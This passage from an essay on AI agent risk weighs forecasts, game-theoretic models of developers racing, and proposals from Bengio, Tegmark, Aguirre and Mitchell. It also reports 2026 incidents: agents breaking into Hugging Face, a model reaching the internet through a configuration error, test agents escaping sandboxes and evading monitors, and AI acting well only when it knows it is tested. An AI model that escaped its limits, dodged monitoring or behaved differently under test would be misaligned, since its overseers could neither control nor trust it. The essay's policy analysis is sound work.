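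A better observation would distinguish between the two readings. Suppose OpenAI gave the same model an ordinary job that it could finish, attached no score to it, and left it a way to contact other agents or gain extra access. A task-bound agent should finish and stop, while an agent with a lasting goal might use the opportunity anyway. If the probability of using it were 0.6 with a lasting goal and 0.05 without one, seeing this happen once would favor a lasting goal by 12 to 1, raising its probability from 56% to about 94%.

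The meaning of "lasting" is not quite obvious for such a system. Each run starts without any memory of earlier runs unless a person or another agent has left notes. But the same model can start every run with the same inclination, as a chess program tries to win every new game. That inclination lasts as long as the model does, though any one plan may last only an afternoon. In July the message board served as memory between runs. It stored the agents' plans and results, much as the shop owner's program did for her text predictor, so new agents could continue work that others had begun. Testing agents one at a time would therefore miss part of the danger.

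Another approach is to look at the training. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators ask whether misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. If copies of the model saved before those runs also broke the rules when given an impossible task, reward would be a poor explanation. If the behavior appeared only after the runs, and also in unrelated work, the first reading would look much stronger. Behavior that appeared after the runs but only on impossible tasks would be hard for both sides to explain, and it may be the most likely result.

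Bengio told CBS News that AI systems already behave well when they know somebody is testing them, so good behavior in an obvious test shows very little. To be convincing, the experiment would need to use real work, or tasks the agent couldn't distinguish from it, and run long enough to catch an action that happens in one run out of a thousand. At that rate, there is an 89% chance that the action would not appear in 122 runs.

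### Which agents the forecast counts

The July agents are stronger than software that books a flight but weaker than an agent that pursues long-range goals in many domains with little supervision. So when someone says that agents have arrived, it matters a great deal which kind they mean.

In the first section's example, the probability of strong agents was 0.20, and the risk of catastrophe was 0.10 if they were built and 0.001 if they weren't, for a total of about 0.021. Suppose the July incident persuades someone to raise the probability of strong agents to 0.30. She should probably also raise the risk without them, because weaker agents have turned out to be more dangerous than she thought. If she raises that risk to 0.005, her total is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.005, or about 0.034.

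Confusing the July agents with strong ones would make her figure too high or too low. Someone who sets P(A) to 1 because agents already exist, but leaves P(C|A) at 0.10, gets about three times her total. A skeptic who cuts the risk from strong agents to 0.01, because the July agents showed no aim beyond the benchmark, gets about a fifth of her total. But the July agents are poor evidence about what goals a stronger one would have.

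Some of the current alarm is about systems that nobody has built yet. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as expecting that, if AI enters a feedback loop of self-improvement, the resulting systems could very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict. That forecast is about what future systems will be able to do, and whether they would try depends on their goals. The July agents offer one worrying precedent for those goals, from a benchmark that many of them could not pass honestly.

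## Whether developers could hold back from building agents

A developer who worries about strong agents could decline to build them, but it has to consider what its rivals will do. In a game that illustrates this problem, two developers each choose whether to build tools or agents. The table gives the first developer's payoff, then the second's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters much.

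| | Second builds tools | Second builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| First builds tools | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First builds agents | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second developer builds tools, the first gets 4 points from building agents and 3 from building tools. If the second builds agents, the first gets 2 from agents and 1 from tools. Agents earn the first developer one more point either way, and the same is true for the second. So both build agents and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both built tools. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither developer is reckless or greedy.

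If a government fines anyone who builds agents f points, agents bring 4 − f or 2 − f, while tools still bring 3 or 1. Tools are therefore better whenever f is more than 1. Both developers then build tools, get 3 each and pay no fine, so they should welcome the fine as long as it applies to both. If it applies only to the first developer, that developer builds tools and gets 1, while its rival builds agents and gets 4.

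Drexler would fill in the table differently. If agents add no value and cost half a point more to build and test, a developer gets 3 from tools and 2.5 from agents whatever its rival does, so there is no race to stop. The danger comes from people who misjudge the payoffs or who want to do harm. A fine may still deter an executive who wrongly expects agents to bring 4, but it probably won't deter somebody who wants to cause a disaster. On this view, governments need good policing and strong defenses more than a treaty.

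The first table seems more accurate for companies buying today's coding agents, since supervised agents raised programmers' output more than autocomplete did. But this is weak evidence about the payoff from strong agents.

### What two developers leave out

The fine deters developers from building agents only if inspectors can detect the agents. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the minimum effective fine is five times what it would be if they caught every violation. They could probably find a huge training run, but not every customer who turns a capable tool into an agent by running it in a loop.

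There are also more than two developers, and the more of them that sign an agreement, the more likely it is that at least one will break it.

Holding back is easier if the developers choose again every year. Suppose each will build agents forever once the other has. A developer that builds agents first gains one point that year and loses one point in every later year. If a point next year is worth δ points now, the later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) points now, which is at least the one point gained when δ is at least one half. Two reasonably patient developers could therefore keep to tools without any fine, provided each can see what the other is building. But this fails if the first to build agents gets a permanent lead, because the other can't punish it afterwards.

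The largest omission is a catastrophe that hurts everyone. Suppose each developer who builds agents adds a probability p of a disaster that takes 100 points from every developer. The gain from building falls from 1 to 1 − 100p, so building is worthwhile only if p is below 1%. A developer who estimates p at 0.5% will go ahead even if others estimate it at 5% and hold back. The most optimistic developer then sets the risk for the other developers and for everyone else in the world, whose losses aren't in the table.

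### Would safe AI make an agreement easier?

Bengio and colleagues hope that safe access to the benefits of AI would help countries agree on rules against the worst risks. In the game, if Scientist AI is worth an extra 0.6 points only to a developer who sticks to tools, the advantage of building agents falls from 1 to 0.4, and a much smaller fine is enough to deter it. But a developer who builds agents can use Scientist AI too. Every payoff in the table then rises by 0.6, and the advantage of building agents remains 1.

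So there is much more reason for this hope if access has conditions. Countries might share a powerful medical system only with other countries that admit inspectors. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this, and it would be awkward for anyone who wants the medicine to reach everybody.

Bengio has since become more urgent. He told CBS News that companies should stop developing ever more capable systems, and that the need to stop is greatest for the computing power used to train the next generation. He said most computing power goes into training future machines instead of using existing ones to benefit society.

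A limit on training would slow the development of agents, but it would also slow Scientist AI, which would probably need a very large training run too. To favor safe designs, the limit would need an exemption for them, and someone would have to check that when a developer claimed the exemption, the system really had no goals.

Bengio is also encouraged by the pandemic, when countries acted quickly without waiting a decade for an international agreement. But a government that closed its schools expected to protect its own people whatever its neighbors did, whereas in the first table a developer who holds back alone does worse. Bengio's comparison works if governments come to see agents as a danger to their own people.

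### A race nobody can win

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues that developers should hold back. His 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* attacks a strategy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called an "entente". Under it, democracies would develop AI quickly, deny their adversaries chips, and offer the benefits to countries that supported them. Tegmark thinks China would respond by racing too, and both sides would neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can control it.

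If he is right, a country has a reason to stop even without a treaty. He wants the United States and China each to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they have for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standards. AGI would stay off the market until somebody showed how to control it, and the standards would also cover its development, as existing rules do for research that could start a pandemic. The two countries could later harmonize their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

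Tegmark wants the safety case to be quantitative, and mentions that jet engines must fail less than once in a million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an AI meets that standard, a developer would need about three million hours without a failure. Ten thousand copies of the AI could together run for that many hours in under two weeks. But the test would prove little if the AI could tell that it was being tested.

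Tegmark also uses "tool AI" broadly, to mean AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals. The term includes self-driving cars, which Karnofsky treated as a standard example of an agent. Tegmark's plan therefore prohibits uncontrollable systems but permits agents that a developer can show are under control.

The plan needs governments to accept his payoffs, and some people will not. One reader of the essay suggested that the real disagreement is whether losing control to AI is worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose a democracy thinks it would be a disaster if only a dictatorship had agents, and scores that outcome −10 instead of 1. If it believes the dictatorship is building agents, it gains 12 points by building its own, and no plausible fine will stop it. If it is sure the dictatorship is not building them, it still gains only 1 point by doing so. For such a country,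 reliable inspection matters far more than the size of the fine.

Tegmark has also described a camp within AI safety whose members think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group should build it. This can make sense for one laboratory. If its agents carry a 5% risk of disaster and a rival's carry 20%, building them first might reduce the danger. But two rival laboratories can each believe that their own agents are safer, and at least one of them must be wrong.

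### Autonomous, general and intelligent

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) tries to identify which systems to stop. He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would let people build self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow; modest personal assistants, which may be autonomous and general but are not very capable; and expert systems that only answer questions, which are not autonomous.

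He would use liability to keep developers away from the combination, rather than rely on a simple ban. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their systems caused even if nobody could prove negligence. Executives might in some cases be criminally liable. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

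Liability acts as the kind of fine needed in the game, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. Aguirre partly addresses this by adding personal liability and letting judges halt dangerous work in advance. He also says that liability is ultimately not the right way to prevent large public disasters, and wants licensing as well.

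He also proposes limits on computing as a backstop to liability. No AI output could depend on more than 10^27 operations in total, which was more than any system had used when he wrote, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second. These limits are easier to check than autonomy, partly because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The chips could also be designed to help verify their location. If a chip returns a signed message within a thousandth of a second of being contacted, it can't be more than about 150 kilometers away, because nothing travels faster than light.

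Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms could weaken a limit on computing. They have cut the computing needed for a given level of image recognition by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with the most capable AI, a system that needs ten times the limit today would fit under it in about two and a half years. He also thinks that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others, so it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to plan badly, or to avoid questions about what to do.

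A question-answering system that won't discuss what to do is less useful to a doctor or a minister, and a competitor may offer one that will. Aguirre's other answer is closer to Drexler's AI services, which he cites. People could combine many limited components under human oversight, and the plan's limits on computing would make this cheaper relative to training one enormous system. This is probably the best feature of his plan, because it makes limited systems more attractive to developers as well as punishing the wrong choice.

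Aguirre says that at least the United States and China must first each decide not to build superintelligence, then agree on how to verify it. He notes that armies have chosen not to create cloned supersoldiers, but that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want isn't great.

### A case that doesn't need a catastrophe

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reach a similar prohibition by a different route. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They rank systems by how much of a program's behavior the AI model controls:

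1. The model produces output that has no effect on what the program does next.
2. It chooses between paths that a programmer wrote.
3. It chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
4. It decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. It writes new code and runs it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes building systems at its fifth level of autonomy, where a system can write and run code beyond limits set in advance. The paper considers 14 values, including privacy, security, truthfulness and fairness, and finds that many of the risks grow as people give up control. An agent that buys things for its owner could empty the owner's bank account. An outsider could hijack an agent, have it send away confidential files, and use them to damage the owner's reputation or find new victims. These harms don't require an agent with a long-range goal, and the argument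 doesn't depend on whether AI could take over.

They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People compared several warning systems and found the mistake. The delay caused by human approval is sometimes the reason to require it.

The argument is politically useful because it is broad enough for people who find talk of superintelligence silly to accept. But it doesn't explain why the line belongs at the fifth level, since many of the same harms occur at the fourth. Mitchell and colleagues reply that at the first four levels developers still control which code an agent can use, so they can block some of the damage. They also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That claim was easier to make in early 2025, before large numbers of programmers began using agents that write and run code.

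Most of those agents are supposed to work within limits, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on whether the limits hold. OpenAI meant to isolate its July agents, but they crossed Mitchell's line without anyone deciding to let them. This suggests that developers would have to do more than avoid building such systems on purpose.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first response to the July break-in was to stop running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools. This came closer to restricting agents than most of what followed. OpenAI said that meeting higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

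The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold for longer, but smaller runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company. He evidently didn't expect OpenAI's pause to stop other developers.

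Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. Before restarting on October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what they found and said no agent could easily have got out while hiding from its monitors.

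The pauses show that a leading company will stop for a short time without a law or a treaty, although in the simple game it should keep going. OpenAI stopped partly because an agent that attacks other companies is a legal and commercial problem for its developer. It also lost little ground by stopping. METR's time horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every 137 days, so an 11-day delay leaves a developer about 6% behind on that measure. A developer that would accept this might refuse a two-year delay, which would leave it behind by a factor of about 40.

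OpenAI also resumed training much the same kind of system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during this training. In Bengio's terms, that reduces the agents' affordances but does not change their goal-directedness. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said they had found further weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Less than a month later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

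### Promises about pace and oversight

Amodei, whose entente Tegmark had criticized for its haste, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. This is roughly what we would expect from the game, because a company loses much less ground by admitting evaluators than by slowing down alone.

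Evaluators could still make the more expensive steps possible. In the repeated game, two developers can hold back without a fine if each can see what the other is doing, and evaluators at both companies might make this visible. But the evaluators would have to be free to report what they saw, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its research.

On September 29 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face no fine, only whatever embarrassment followed. Like Amodei's first step, it concerns how companies supervise their systems, so a company could comply in full and still build the strongest agent it could.

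The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that through it the two countries would try to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other directly of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Shared tests and warnings would help each country learn what its rival is building, but they wouldn't oblige either to stop.

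After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If both armies kept to this, it would limit agents in the area where the pressure for speed is greatest. But the leaders' written statements don't mention it, and "involved" could mean only that an officer has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said that China's army wants AI partly to act faster than its adversaries.

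Calls for stronger measures have continued. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to depart from the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump, who could veto such a law, said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Ansari's ban, as she worded it, would also apply to superintelligence rather than agents, so it would prohibit a superhuman Scientist AI with no goals but allow an agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.
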